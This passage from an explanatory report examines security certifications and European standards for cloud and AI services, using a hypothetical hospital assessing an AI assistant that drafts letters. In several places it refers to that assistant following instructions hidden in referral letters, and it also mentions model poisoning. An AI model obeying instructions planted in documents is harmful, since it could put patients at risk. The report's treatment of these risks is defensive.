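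These audits can be extensive. Schoenfeld's *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits* describes one in which Ernst & Young examined 92 controls at Amazon Web Services, including controls on encrypted data transfers and software development. But as with ISO/IEC 27001, the company partly sets the criteria it is judged against. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Illustrative Type 2 SOC 2® Report* (2023), a sample for real reports to follow, the auditor judges whether controls give reasonable assurance that the company kept its service commitments. An auditor therefore has little reason to test for resistance to prompt injection if the company never promised it.

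The first thing to look for in a SOC 2 report is the auditor's signed opinion. In Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, an auditor recalls reading a "SOC 2" that a supplier had written entirely itself. It had a system description, a list of controls and a statement from management, but no opinion from an accounting firm.

### Certifying the management of AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI. It requires a management system for developing or using AI responsibly. CyberSaint's *What is ISO 42001 Certification?* lists 38 controls under nine objectives, and a company selects from them through another statement of applicability. The controls extend well beyond security to matters such as data governance, transparency, bias and human oversight. Audits have the same two stages and regular surveillance. Since 2025, a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006,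 has set rules for certification bodies, including how to calculate audit time and when to withdraw a certificate.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that a model has passed a security test, though customers may assume it does because the standard's name mentions AI. Suppose the seller tests its assistant with 50 hidden instructions and the assistant follows five. The seller records the result, restricts which letters the assistant can fetch, and has a manager accept the remaining risk. An auditor could find no fault with this process, because the standard sets no maximum success rate for attacks and does not require the auditor to try any malicious prompts. A separate document, ISO/IEC 27090, covers threats to AI systems.

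The certificate also has little legal weight under the AI Act. CyberSaint notes that it gives no presumption of conformity, and BSI, a certification body that sells these audits, says the standard does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation.

Anthropic (2025) said that its certificate independently validated its framework for identifying, assessing and reducing AI risks, and that the framework includes rigorous testing. This is evidence that Anthropic has a testing process, but a customer who wants to know how its models performed needs the test results.

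### What three providers publish

Large AI companies publish summaries of their certificates in varying detail. The table compares OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), OpenAI's trust portal, a support page from Anthropic, and *Do you have SOC2 or ISO27001 certification* from the French model maker Mistral.

| Provider | Certificates and reports | Products named | Excluded or unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
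| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type 2; ISO/IEC 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701 | Eight business products, including the API and ChatGPT for Healthcare | Consumer ChatGPT plans are not listed; two business products lack one of the three main entries |
| Anthropic | SOC 2 Types 1 and 2; ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | Commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API | The page excludes the Free, Pro and Max plans and refers their users elsewhere |
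| Mistral | SOC 2 Type 2; ISO/IEC 27001 and 27701 | None | The page gives no scope; customers can request the reports |

A doctor who pastes a patient's letter into a personal ChatGPT account is therefore using a product that is not on OpenAI's list, even if the hospital has bought a listed one.

OpenAI publishes the most detail, but its pages differ on which products its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers. The July 2026 matrix includes ChatGPT for Healthcare, while the announcement of the certificate on the trust portal lists only the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. The announcement may be older, but it would be safer for a hospital to check that the certificate itself lists the healthcare product. The portal also refers to the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 27017 and the 2019 editions of 27018 and 27701, all of which ISO has since replaced.

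OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report runs from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 and covers every category except processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Even a report that included this category would probably not prove that the doses in the model's drafts are correct, because auditors test the controls around the processing.

Mistral says on its page only that it "complies with" the frameworks. Its AI Studio is also available on the infrastructure of OUTSCALE, a French cloud company that advertises ISO/IEC 27001, 27017 and 27018 certificates and a French certificate for hosting health data. Those certificates belong to OUTSCALE, so they are good evidence about its data centres but not about Mistral's own software and staff.

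### The hospital reads its supplier's documents

Suppose that in December 2026 the seller sends the hospital the cloud host's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and the seller's own SOC 2 Type 2 report.

The hospital's security officer first checks which legal entity the certificate names. It names the cloud host, but the hospital's contract is with the seller. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* tells customers that they are not automatically certified by association. The same check applies within a corporate group. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) records an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the American company, so a customer whose contract is with a European subsidiary should ask whether the certificate covers that subsidiary.

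She then compares the products and regions on the certificate with the hospital's order. The certificate covers the host's storage and virtual machines, but not the new model-hosting service that runs the assistant. It lists data centres in Dublin and Amsterdam, but the contract promises processing in Frankfurt. That promise does not put Frankfurt within the audit's scope, so she asks the host for an updated certificate or separate evidence covering both the model-hosting service and the Frankfurt location.

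The seller's report ends on 30 June, which leaves more than five months uncovered. Companies often fill such a gap with a bridge letter, an unaudited statement from management that nothing important has changed. She also checks the ISO certificate's expiry date and edition. Companies had to move from the 2013 edition to the 2022 edition by 31 October 2025, according to Amtivo's *ISO 27001:2022 Published*, so a certificate that still names the 2013 edition is out of date.

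The auditor's opinion on the seller is favourable, but the test results contain an exception. Three of 25 employees who left the company still had working accounts a week later. An auditor can consider this too minor to change the opinion, but it matters more to the hospital because someone might have used those accounts to open patient letters. The officer asks which systems the three accounts could access, whether anyone used them and what the seller has changed since.

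The report also leaves out the cloud host's controls and lists the ones the seller assumes the host performs, such as guarding the buildings and separating tenants. She needs the host's own SOC 2 report to check those assumptions. Neither document mentions the model maker, although the hospital depends on it for weights that nobody has tampered with.

The last list names the controls that the hospital must operate itself. SOC 2 reports usually include such controls, and the reports examined in Mondaq's *The evolution of SOC reporting* contained 8.9 of them on average. The hospital has to close the accounts of departing doctors, require a second login factor and keep the list of who may open which records up to date. If it neglects these tasks, a criminal with a stolen password can read letters even though every control at the seller works as the auditor described.

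### Do certified companies suffer fewer breaches?

Critics object that these schemes certify management and paperwork, which attackers can ignore. Research partly supports them. *Assessor Experiences in CMMC Level 2 Certification Assessments* (2026), a study of a US defence scheme, reviews earlier work showing that organisations often put passing the assessment ahead of improving their security. Product certification has a similar problem. *Chain of trust* (2024) found vendors that responded to a newly discovered vulnerability by narrowing the certified scope instead of fixing the product and having it certified again. It also describes a network camera that was certified on the assumption that its network interface was secure.

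The evidence behind a certificate may also be poor. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a company that sells compliance software, of fabricating evidence and using audit firms that approved reports without proper checks (deepdelver, *Delve*, 2026). The allegations are unsettled, but they already matter to customers. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that companies that relied on flawed certificates may bear the legal consequences themselves.

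Amtivo, which sells ISO/IEC 27001 audits, accepts that the standard cannot prevent breaches but says it can improve prevention and make responses faster and more consistent. This is plausible, because a company that has to list its assets, remove old accounts and rehearse its response to incidents should be harder to attack than one that does not, and a yearly audit makes these tasks harder to postpone.

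The effect of security controls on breaches is hard to measure because companies often invest in security after an attack, which can make protection look harmful in simple comparisons. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* addressed this with a survey of Israeli firms, using their answers about a cybersecurity directive to separate differences in protection from reactions to past incidents. It found that firms with more security controls were less likely to suffer a breach. This supports the controls that certificates are meant to encourage, though the study did not test certificates.

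The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic technical protection, are 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. The comparison does not show how much of this difference the scheme caused, because careful organisations are more likely to seek a certificate. Cyber Essentials also requires specific measures, such as firewalls and prompt updates, so the result does not readily apply to ISO/IEC 27001, which lets companies choose their own controls.

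Most research on ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 has measured something other than their effect on security. Mirtsch et al. asked 125 certified German companies about their motives for certification, the effects they had noticed and the obstacles they met. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) examined how 76 ISO/IEC 27001 certifications affected companies' market value. Schoenfeld found that companies with SOC audits paid about $900,000 a year more in audit-related fees, which suggests that they find the reports valuable, perhaps because corporate customers demand them. Breach records are a poor basis for measuring the effect on security, since industry estimates cited in *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) put the true number of breaches at 3 to 30 times the reported number.

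Relying on certification is therefore reasonable for the stolen password, because the controls are well understood and there is evidence that such controls work. For the letter with the hidden line, the hospital instead needs the results of simulated attacks on the assistant as it will run, with its retrieval store connected and its real access rules in place.

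## What do European cloud security schemes add?

The hospital's supplier sent an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 report, but German law normally requires a C5 audit report before a hospital may put patient data in a cloud. C5 is the Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue, published by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which is unrelated to the British certification company BSI.

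C5 is one of several European schemes for cloud services. France has SecNumCloud, and the EU has been working since 2019 on a scheme for all member states. These schemes add a minimum list of controls that a provider cannot shorten, and some also add rules about which governments can reach the data. They add little that addresses attacks on AI models. The one catalogue written to address such attacks dates from 2021, and the BSI has decided not to update it.

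### How a C5 audit works

The BSI first published C5 in 2016. Its *Criteria catalogue C5* describes C5 as a set of minimum requirements for professional cloud providers, their auditors and their customers. Auditors can still use the 2020 edition, BSI's *Kriterienkatalog Cloud Computing C5:2020*, which has 121 criteria. Most of the criteria cover familiar subjects such as physical security, access rights, encryption, logging, software development and recovery from failures.

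One less familiar group of C5 criteria covers government requests for customer data. The provider's legal experts must check whether each request has a valid legal basis. The provider must tell the affected customer unless the law forbids it, and may hand over only the data that the request covers. According to heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*, C5 also requires providers and their parent companies to disclose which country's law they are subject to. A hospital can therefore learn from a C5 report that its host has an American parent company, but C5 does not disqualify the host for that reason.

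A provider must meet C5's basic criteria and may also meet the additional criteria if its customers need more protection. The mandatory basic criteria make C5 less flexible than ISO/IEC 27001, which leaves the choice of controls to the company.

The audit resembles a SOC 2 audit and also produces a Type 1 or Type 2 report. The BSI doesn't choose the auditors or review their reports. It leaves that work to customers, so a hospital gets little from a report it doesn't read.

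### What C5:2026 changed

The BSI published a new edition, C5:2026, on 7 April. It has 168 criteria in 17 domains and includes the requirements that the planned EU scheme would set at its middle level, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* (2026). The EU scheme's drafters had based that level on C5:2020. The auditing firm KPMG counts 14 controls for managing encryption keys in the new edition, up from two in C5:2020.

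C5:2026 adds two criteria for containers. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run, and cloud hosts often run model servers this way. *Is Kubernetes ready for BSI C5:2026?* (2026), a summary by the consultancy KolTEQ, explains that providers must inventory containers, scan them for vulnerabilities and malicious components, separate customers' data and sign the containers cryptographically. If an intruder replaced the hospital's model server with an altered copy, the signature check should expose it.

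The supply-chain criteria address a gap that the hospital's security officer found in her supplier's documents, which did not mention the model maker. Providers must assess each company that works for them before hiring it and at least once a year afterwards. They must also tell customers which subcontractors process their data. A subcontractor may see customer data only if a risk assessment justifies it and the customer agrees.

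Another criterion requires cloud providers to approve any update or content from a component supplier before it enters the service. Model weights arguably count as such content. If so, the provider would have to approve each new version from the model maker, though its approval would not prove that nobody had poisoned the model during training.

Two criteria cover confidential computing, in which a chip processes data in protected memory that the machine's operator should be unable to read. Providers must document which parts of the service are protected and give customers a way to check what code is running. KolTEQ describes a scale for these checks, from weak, where the provider manages the check, to very strong, where the customer runs it in a fully trusted environment. Two hosts that advertise confidential computing could offer a hospital very different assurance, so the officer should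 ask where the model-hosting service falls on this scale.

The last group of requirements addresses the risk that quantum computers could break some of today's encryption. A provider must list the cryptography it uses, prioritize what is most vulnerable and hardest to replace, and have a plan for moving to resistant methods. It must also review each year the risk that someone records encrypted data now to decrypt it later. This risk matters more to hospitals than to most customers, because a diagnosis of a hereditary disease stays sensitive for the patient's whole life and may also concern the patient's children.

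Published accounts differ on when the new criteria take effect. Digital Policy Alert reports that they apply to audits that begin on or after 1 June 2027, while KPMG says they apply to assessment periods from that date. An audit that starts in July 2027 and examines the preceding 12 months would use the new edition under Digital Policy Alert's reading but could use the old one under KPMG's. A hospital that wants the container and confidential-computing criteria tested should therefore name the 2026 edition, which providers may already use, in its contract.

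In December 2025, Rödl & Partner expected the coming edition of C5 to extend to AI (*BSI C5*, 2025), but the summaries by KPMG, KolTEQ and Digital Policy Alert list no new criteria specific to AI models.

### The German rule for patient data

Section 393 of the fifth book of Germany's Social Code allows hospitals, doctors, health insurers and their processors to handle health data in a cloud only under certain conditions, including a current C5 report covering the basic criteria. The report has had to be Type 2 since 1 July 2025, as Rödl & Partner explain. The hospital must also carry out the controls that the report assigns to customers. Under a German regulation, a provider can temporarily use other evidence, such as an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, if it also has a plan for obtaining the C5 report.

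The documents the hospital received in December 2026 do not meet this rule on their own. The host's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate could help only under the temporary exception, and it doesn't cover the model-hosting service anyway. The seller's SOC 2 report covers many of the same subjects as C5, but no auditor has tested the seller against the BSI's criteria.

The officer should ask both companies for C5 Type 2 reports. The host's report would cover the data centres and the model server if they are in scope, but not the seller's application, whose access rules decide which letters a doctor can search. If the seller has no report of its own, it should show which exception it relies on and when its auditor will finish. Until then, it is safest to test the assistant with invented letters.

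This rule protects patients better than a free choice of certificate would, because a supplier cannot leave out an inconvenient basic control. It also favours large, established suppliers, which can more easily manage audits that heise online describes as extensive and expensive. A small supplier may therefore lose a contract even if its assistant is better.

### AIC4 and the limits of auditing a model

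In 2021, the BSI published a separate catalogue for AI, the *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* (AIC4). It covers security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias, and applies from a model's development to its daily operation. The BSI wrote it before ChatGPT existed, mainly for techniques such as deep neural networks and tasks such as classifying images or processing text and speech.

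AIC4 builds on C5. For example, C5 requires a provider to manage its risks systematically, and criterion SR-02 of AIC4 extends this to attacks specific to AI, including those that extract data from a model. Criterion DM-02 requires access controls for training and input data. EX-01 and EX-02 require the provider to analyse whether customers need explanations of the model's results and, if so, to take suitable measures. The BSI says customers usually need both reports, C5 for conventional security and AIC4 for the AI.

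An AIC4 report could show the hospital whether the provider had considered that a letter in the retrieval store might manipulate the assistant, but it would not establish whether the assistant resists such letters. The BSI considers it an open question how far robustness can be audited, and warns that a report alone doesn't show that a model is robust enough for a customer's purpose. The provider must disclose how robust its service is and the limits of that robustness, and the customer then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. An AIC4 audit also doesn't assess whether the provider handles personal data lawfully.

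AIC4 is voluntary and has no certification procedure. Providers do not report their audits to the BSI, so there is no official count of how many have used it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral do not list AIC4 in the compliance summaries compared earlier.

The BSI has left the AIC4 catalogue unchanged and has named no direct successor. It says international work on criteria and tests for AI is still moving quickly, and it wants AIC4 to contribute to that work. This is a sensible reason not to write a competing national standard, but it leaves customers with a catalogue older than the products they are buying.

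### An EU scheme without a final text

A French host that wants German hospitals as customers currently needs to show that it meets two national schemes. Cloud Temple (2025), for instance, announced that it complied with Germany's C5 after obtaining France's SecNumCloud. The European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS) would let providers earn one certificate that every member state recognises. ENISA has been drafting it under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019.

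That law provides for three assurance levels. Basic certificates address known, simple risks. Substantial certificates also address attackers with limited skills and resources, such as a criminal who uses a stolen password. High certificates address advanced attacks by people with significant skills and resources, such as a foreign intelligence service. They also require tests that imitate such attackers. A technical specification from CEN and CENELEC, *Three-level approach for a set of cybersecurity requirements for cloud services*, already uses the same levels. Some of its requirements apply at all three levels and become more extensive at the higher ones.

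The member states could not agree whether the scheme should also protect data from foreign law. Earlier drafts would have reserved the top certificates for providers that non-European governments could not compel to hand over data. In practice this would have excluded American companies unless they worked through European partners. A draft from March 2024 removed the requirement, but the dispute continued. Cullen International, a regulatory research firm, notes that a final draft is still pending.

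Lobbying records at the German parliament show both positions. Airbus wants an additional security level for sensitive and security-critical data, according to Lobbyregister's *Anpassung des EUCS hinsichtlich Aufnahme einer zusätzlichen Sicherheitsstufe High+* (2025). The American Chamber of Commerce in Germany wants the scheme to cover only security, and argues in Lobbyregister's *Beschränkung des European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS)* (2024) that this would save it from failing completely.

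### American orders for data in Frankfurt

The dispute goes back to 2013, when US investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored on a server in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not cover data stored abroad. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court had decided the case. The act requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores the data.

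Suppose the hospital's cloud host belongs to an American group and processes data in Frankfurt, as its contract promises. A US court could still order the group to produce a patient's letter if the group can retrieve it from Frankfurt. Choosing a European region therefore doesn't determine who can demand the data. Choosing a European-owned host doesn't fully remove this risk either, because US courts can also claim jurisdiction over a European company that does enough business in the United States.

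European law can forbid what the American order requires. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court order alone does not justify handing over personal data. The order must be based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, or the host must find another lawful ground for the transfer. The host could ask the US court to withdraw or narrow the order because of this conflict, but if the court refused, the host would have to break one of the two laws.

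US intelligence agencies have a separate power under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government compel American communications providers to help it collect the messages of foreigners outside the United States. A court approves the programme's general rules each year but does not issue a warrant for each target. Secrecy rules can prevent the provider from telling the customer, so the C5 criterion on notifying customers would not help.

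It is hard to establish how often this affects European customers. Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, told a French Senate inquiry under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French consent. He added that this had not happened. Both statements matter to a hospital, because the legal power exists even though Microsoft reports no use of it in such cases.

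### The Data Privacy Framework after Latombe

The same surveillance powers have repeatedly disrupted ordinary transfers of personal data to the United States. The EU's Court of Justice struck down one transfer arrangement in 2015 and its replacement in 2020. Under the current one, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, the Commission decided in July 2023 that American companies that join the framework protect personal data adequately. European organisations can therefore send them data without additional transfer safeguards.

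The decision relies on new American limits on surveillance and on a Data Protection Review Court, which hears complaints from Europeans. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it. He argued that the American review court was not independent and that US agencies could collect data in bulk without a judge's prior approval. The General Court rejected both arguments on 3 September 2025. It found that the review court had enough guarantees of independence and held that judicial review after collection could suffice.

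The General Court assessed the American safeguards as they stood in July 2023 and did not decide whether later changes had weakened them. In January 2025, for example, President Trump dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews how intelligence agencies follow the new limits. The Commission must monitor such changes and can suspend its decision. Latombe's appeal to the Court of Justice in October 2025 left the framework in force but its future uncertain.

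The framework matters to the hospital mainly if data leaves Europe. Section 393 allows processing in Germany, elsewhere in the EU, or in a country whose data protection the Commission considers adequate. If the Court of Justice annulled the adequacy decision for the US, a supplier could no longer rely on it to process patient letters in Virginia. Frankfurt would still qualify as a location, but the framework doesn't protect a supplier there from a US order.

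### SecNumCloud and C3A

France's cloud security scheme, SecNumCloud, includes protection from foreign law. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, grants the qualification after an outside evaluation. The current version, 3.2, dates from 2022 and combines detailed technical requirements with ownership rules. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU and keep customer data there. No single owner from outside the EU may hold more than 24% of the capital or voting rights, and all such owners together may hold no more than 39%.

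A qualified provider can still use foreign technology, but a supplier under non-EU control must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, qualified in December 2025 with a service built on Google's cloud software and run by French staff. A hospital could use such a service to get American technology with less exposure to orders from US authorities, though the hospital would still depend on Google for updates.

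Germany assesses cloud autonomy separately from security. On 27 April 2026, the BSI published its Criteria enabling Cloud Computing Autonomy (C3A) as a non-binding framework (Digital Policy Alert, *Federal Office for Information Security published Criteria enabling Cloud Computing Autonomy (C3A)*, 2026). C3A assesses how far customers can control their data and processes independently of the provider, even if the relationship breaks down. A provider must meet C5's security requirements to qualify for the assessment (cloudmagazin, 2026).

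C3A covers six areas of sovereignty, which KPMG lists as strategic, data, legal and jurisdictional, operational, supply-chain and technology. The BSI took this structure from the EU's Cloud Sovereignty Framework but left out security, which C5 already covers, and environmental sustainability, which is outside the BSI's remit. Like C5, C3A has basic and additional criteria. A hospital could therefore require some of them, such as being able to move its retrieval store to another host, without requiring complete independence from American technology.

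CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, considers C3A too permissive because it still lets providers use the large American cloud companies as subcontractors, according to heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework*. CISPE's members compete with those companies and would gain from a stricter rule, but the objection has merit. If a German seller runs its assistant on an American host, a US court could still order the host to produce any data it can read.

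| Scheme | Main subject | Treatment of foreign law | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5:2026 | Security of cloud services | Providers disclose which law applies to them | Optional until June 2027, when it replaces C5:2020 |
| AIC4 | Security and quality of AI cloud services | Relies on C5 | Voluntary; no update planned |
| C3A | Customers' independence from the provider | One of six areas | Published in April 2026; non-binding |
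| SecNumCloud | Security and protection from non-EU law | Limits foreign ownership and foreign suppliers' access | In use in France |
| EUCS | Security at three assurance levels | Disputed; removed from the 2024 draft | No final text |

### The proposal to revise the Cybersecurity Act

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act that would remove the question of foreign influence from certification. Cullen International explains that EU certificates would address only technical risks and remain voluntary unless another law required them. A separate procedure would deal with suppliers whose links to a foreign state pose a risk.

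The European Commission expects this division to let work on the cloud scheme resume. The division would leave sovereignty partly to the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission described as upcoming when it presented the proposal. That act would require secure, EU-based cloud and AI services for highly critical public-sector uses. A state-run hospital might eventually have to comply, depending on which uses lawmakers include.

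The proposal would also speed up certification by normally giving ENISA 12 months to draft a scheme after the Commission requests one. Organisations could certify their overall security, which the Commission calls their cyber posture, and use the certificate to show compliance with NIS2. A hospital group might then accept the certificate from its seller instead of sending a long questionnaire. However, a certificate for a whole organisation would provide even less information about one assistant than a C5 report does.

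The supplier provisions have changed most since January. The procedure would cover supply chains in 18 critical sectors (European Parliament, *Cybersecurity Act 2*, 2026). The Commission or at least three member states could request a joint risk assessment (Le Monde Informatique, *Cybersecurity Act*, 2026). The original text also let the Commission designate whole countries as a cybersecurity risk, which could have led to their suppliers being excluded from essential infrastructure.

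Member states have reportedly dropped that power because they feared economic retaliation from China. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks* (Kitson, 2026) reported on 3 December that regulators would instead assess individual companies and could still ban equipment. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticised the change, arguing that the EU would lose influence if it did not name its adversaries. The Parliament and the Council must both approve the proposal before it becomes law.

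### The case for and against sovereignty criteria

Supporters of sovereignty criteria argue that ordinary security controls cannot stop a lawful order, because a court can compel even a well-secured host to use its own access. A customer can reduce this risk for stored files by encrypting them with a key that the host never receives. This does not work for an ordinary hosted model, because the server needs readable text to answer a question. The case for considering who owns the host is therefore stronger for AI services than for backups, unless confidential computing prevents the operator from reading the data.

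Supporters also worry about availability. A government could use sanctions or export rules to make a provider suspend a foreign customer, and C5's controls on power supplies and backups would not prevent that. A hospital can manage without its letter-drafting assistant for a week, but it would find it much harder to manage without its patient records if the same company hosted them.

Opponents answer that an owner's nationality is a poor measure of security, because European and American hosts alike can run servers well or leave them unpatched. A rule on shareholdings excludes companies that have passed every technical test, and may leave customers with fewer services and higher prices. Customers may also lose access to the most capable models if developers offer them only on their own servers or through American clouds. Ownership rules also don't protect against stolen passwords or malicious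 referral letters.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different risks, which customers face to different degrees. Foreign governments might want Airbus's designs or the patient records of a clinic that treats ministers or diplomats. For the hospital group's ordinary patients, a criminal with a doctor's password is a far more likely threat than an American court order, so the group would be wrong to accept weaker access controls to get a European-owned provider.

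Germany's separate C5 and C3A criteria suit such a hospital better than SecNumCloud's combined test, because the hospital can require every bidder to meet the C5 security criteria and then decide how much independence to pay for. Another option, often overlooked in the debate about American clouds, is a European host running an American model. The host could do this without giving the model's maker access to the letters, provided the maker agreed to license the weights.

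## What do the European standards for AI security require?

ISO certificates, SOC 2 reports and C5 audits reveal little about how a model behaves under attack. Two European documents cover this directly. ETSI EN 304 223 is a voluntary baseline that is complete and free to download, but it has no special status under the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282 is intended to have that status but is still a draft.

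### Thirteen principles for the life of an AI system

ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The standard builds on a British government code of practice, according to Wired-Gov, and applies to AI models and systems generally. It groups 13 principles into five phases.

| Phase | Principles | Example for the hospital's assistant |
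|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Threat and risk analysis; 4. Human responsibility | The seller trains its developers to prevent weaknesses specific to AI |
| Secure development | 5. Assets; 6. Infrastructure; 7. Supply chain; 8. Documentation; 9. Testing | The seller writes and tests a plan for recovering from an attack on the assistant |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communication with users | The seller explains to doctors where the assistant tends to fail |
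| Secure maintenance | 11. Updates; 12. Monitoring | The model maker supplies security fixes, and the seller passes them on |
| Secure end of life | 13. Disposal | The seller involves the hospital in deleting its data when the assistant closes down |

ETSI gives most of the duties to three kinds of organisation. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators deploy or maintain one, including as a service for other businesses. Data custodians keep the data accurate and control who may use it. One company can have several roles. The seller is a developer because it fine-tuned the model, and it is also a system operator. The model maker is a developer. The hospital is a data custodian, and its doctors are end-users.

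The cloud host runs the model server, so it is a system operator, but it may not be a developer if it only offers someone else's model. ETSI requires only developers to guard an API against attacks, for instance with rate limits. A host that is only an operator has the weaker duty to review its access controls and identify appropriate measures for securing its APIs. The seller should therefore agree on rate limits with the host instead of assuming that the standard imposes them.

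### The main duties in a hosted service

An AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and someone must assess the risk of granting them. To draft a reply about one patient, the assistant needs that patient's letters and perhaps the family doctor's address, but it does not need to search the whole archive. If the seller enforces this limit outside the model, the hidden line in the referral letter cannot override it.

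Developers must put "proportionate protections in place" where model weights could be confidential. ETSI does not define "proportionate", and the provision does not mention operators, although the host keeps the weights on its server. The host does have a general duty to track, authenticate and secure its assets. A model maker has to negotiate any specific protection it wants, such as a limit on which administrators can copy the files.

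Developers must also publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they give to others. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different value. When the host receives the weights, it can compute their hash and compare it with the published one. A mismatch would show that the file had changed on the way, but this check would not detect poisoning during training.

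ETSI allows non-public training data only in the environments where developers train and build models, so the seller has to keep the old letters it used for fine-tuning away from the live service. A break-in at the live service would not expose the fine-tuning copy of the letters, but it could still expose the copies in the retrieval store.

Other duties concern what people are told:

- **Use of data:** operators must explain to end-users in an accessible way how the service uses their data and where it stores and accesses it. ETSI's examples are retraining a model and review by employees or partners, so doctors should learn that the host's staff may read flagged prompts.
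- **Model changes:** operators must announce a model update before they make it. Without such a notice, a hosted assistant could change overnight without any visible change to the screen that doctors use.
- **Unresolved threats:** if developers cannot remove a threat, they must tell operators, who must tell end-users. The model maker would have to warn the seller that the model sometimes follows instructions hidden in documents, and the seller would have to warn the doctors.

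The duty to disclose unresolved threats is especially useful to a hospital, because suppliers are unlikely to mention them in their sales material. But ETSI recommends, and does not require, that the warning include detailed descriptions, possible effects and suggested actions, so a supplier could probably conform with a single sentence in its user guide.

### Turning recommendations into contract terms

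ETSI uses "shall" for what an organisation must do to conform and "should" for recommendations. Of the 72 numbered provisions, 49 contain a "shall" and 23 contain only a "should". Many of the recommendations concern testing and monitoring.

| An organisation must | It is only advised to |
|---|---|
| Test systems before release and before deployment | Use independent testers and share the findings with operators |
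| Log what the system and its users do | Analyse the logs for anomalies and security breaches |
| Supply security updates where possible | Retest after a major update as if the model were new |
| Adapt its disaster recovery plan to attacks on AI | Make sure it can restore a known good state |

A seller could therefore conform if its own staff tested the assistant once and it logged every request without reviewing the logs. The hospital can close this gap by writing the right-hand column into its contract. It could require an outside tester to repeat the attacks whenever the seller changes the model, and ask to see the results.

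The binding provisions also leave a lot to judgement. Operators may consider cost and their own tolerance for risk when they choose controls, so two sellers could both conform while offering very different protection. However, one binding provision requires developers and operators to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so the seller cannot rely on the model maker's published test results alone.

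### Checking a claim of conformity

ETSI points to a companion specification, TS 104 216, for testing whether a system meets the baseline. Wired-Gov reported in January 2026, after the baseline was published, that this specification was still in development. A supplier that claims to conform should therefore name the version of TS 104 216 it used or, if it used none, describe its own tests.

ETSI's older security baseline for connected consumer devices has such a specification, which sets out how to test devices against the baseline. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI's consumer IoT cybersecurity 'conformance assessments'* quotes the German BSI's view that this makes test results comparable. Without a common method, one assessor checking the provision on API attacks might accept any rate limit, while another might send thousands of queries to see whether the limit stops someone from copying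 the model's behaviour.

Hosted services change often, which is another problem for assessors. If the seller passes an assessment in March and switches to a new model in June, the March result provides little evidence about the assistant that doctors then use. ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for such systems. Its specification TS 104 008 sets out a method for automated, ongoing assessment of quality, safety, security, transparency and governance. ETSI has also published TS 104 033, a specification for the computing platforms that run AI. It covers the protection of models and data at rest, in transit and in use, and is aligned with the baseline's five phases. It would suit the cloud host better than the general baseline, which covers platforms only briefly.

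### CEN-CENELEC's draft for high-risk systems

The draft prEN 18282 supports Article 15(5) of the AI Act, so it mainly concerns high-risk systems, but CEN-CENELEC also allow providers of other AI systems to use it. Suppose the seller has added a triage feature that makes the hospital's assistant a high-risk system.

A free sample of the draft includes the table of contents, introduction, scope and some of the definitions. The requirements start at clause 5 and are only in the paid version, so the sample shows which subjects the draft covers but not how strict the requirements are.

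A provider works from a description of its system towards the measures it needs. In the hospital's case the steps might look like this:

1. **Circumstances:** the seller records how the assistant operates and what needs protection. Letters from outside practices enter the retrieval store automatically, and busy doctors rely on the drafts.
2. **Vulnerabilities:** it looks for weaknesses that exist because the system uses AI. The search function treats every stored letter as equally trustworthy.
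3. **Threats:** it considers how someone could exploit them. An attacker could send a forged letter with a false finding.
4. **Risks:** it combines the probability of an incident with the size of the loss. Forgery may be rare, but a wrong dose could kill a patient.
5. **Measures:** it chooses defences, tests them and documents them.

CEN-CENELEC intend the results to feed into the provider's general risk management, for which they are drafting another standard. The seller could therefore manage security risks together with other risks, such as biased triage.

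### Detecting a forged letter

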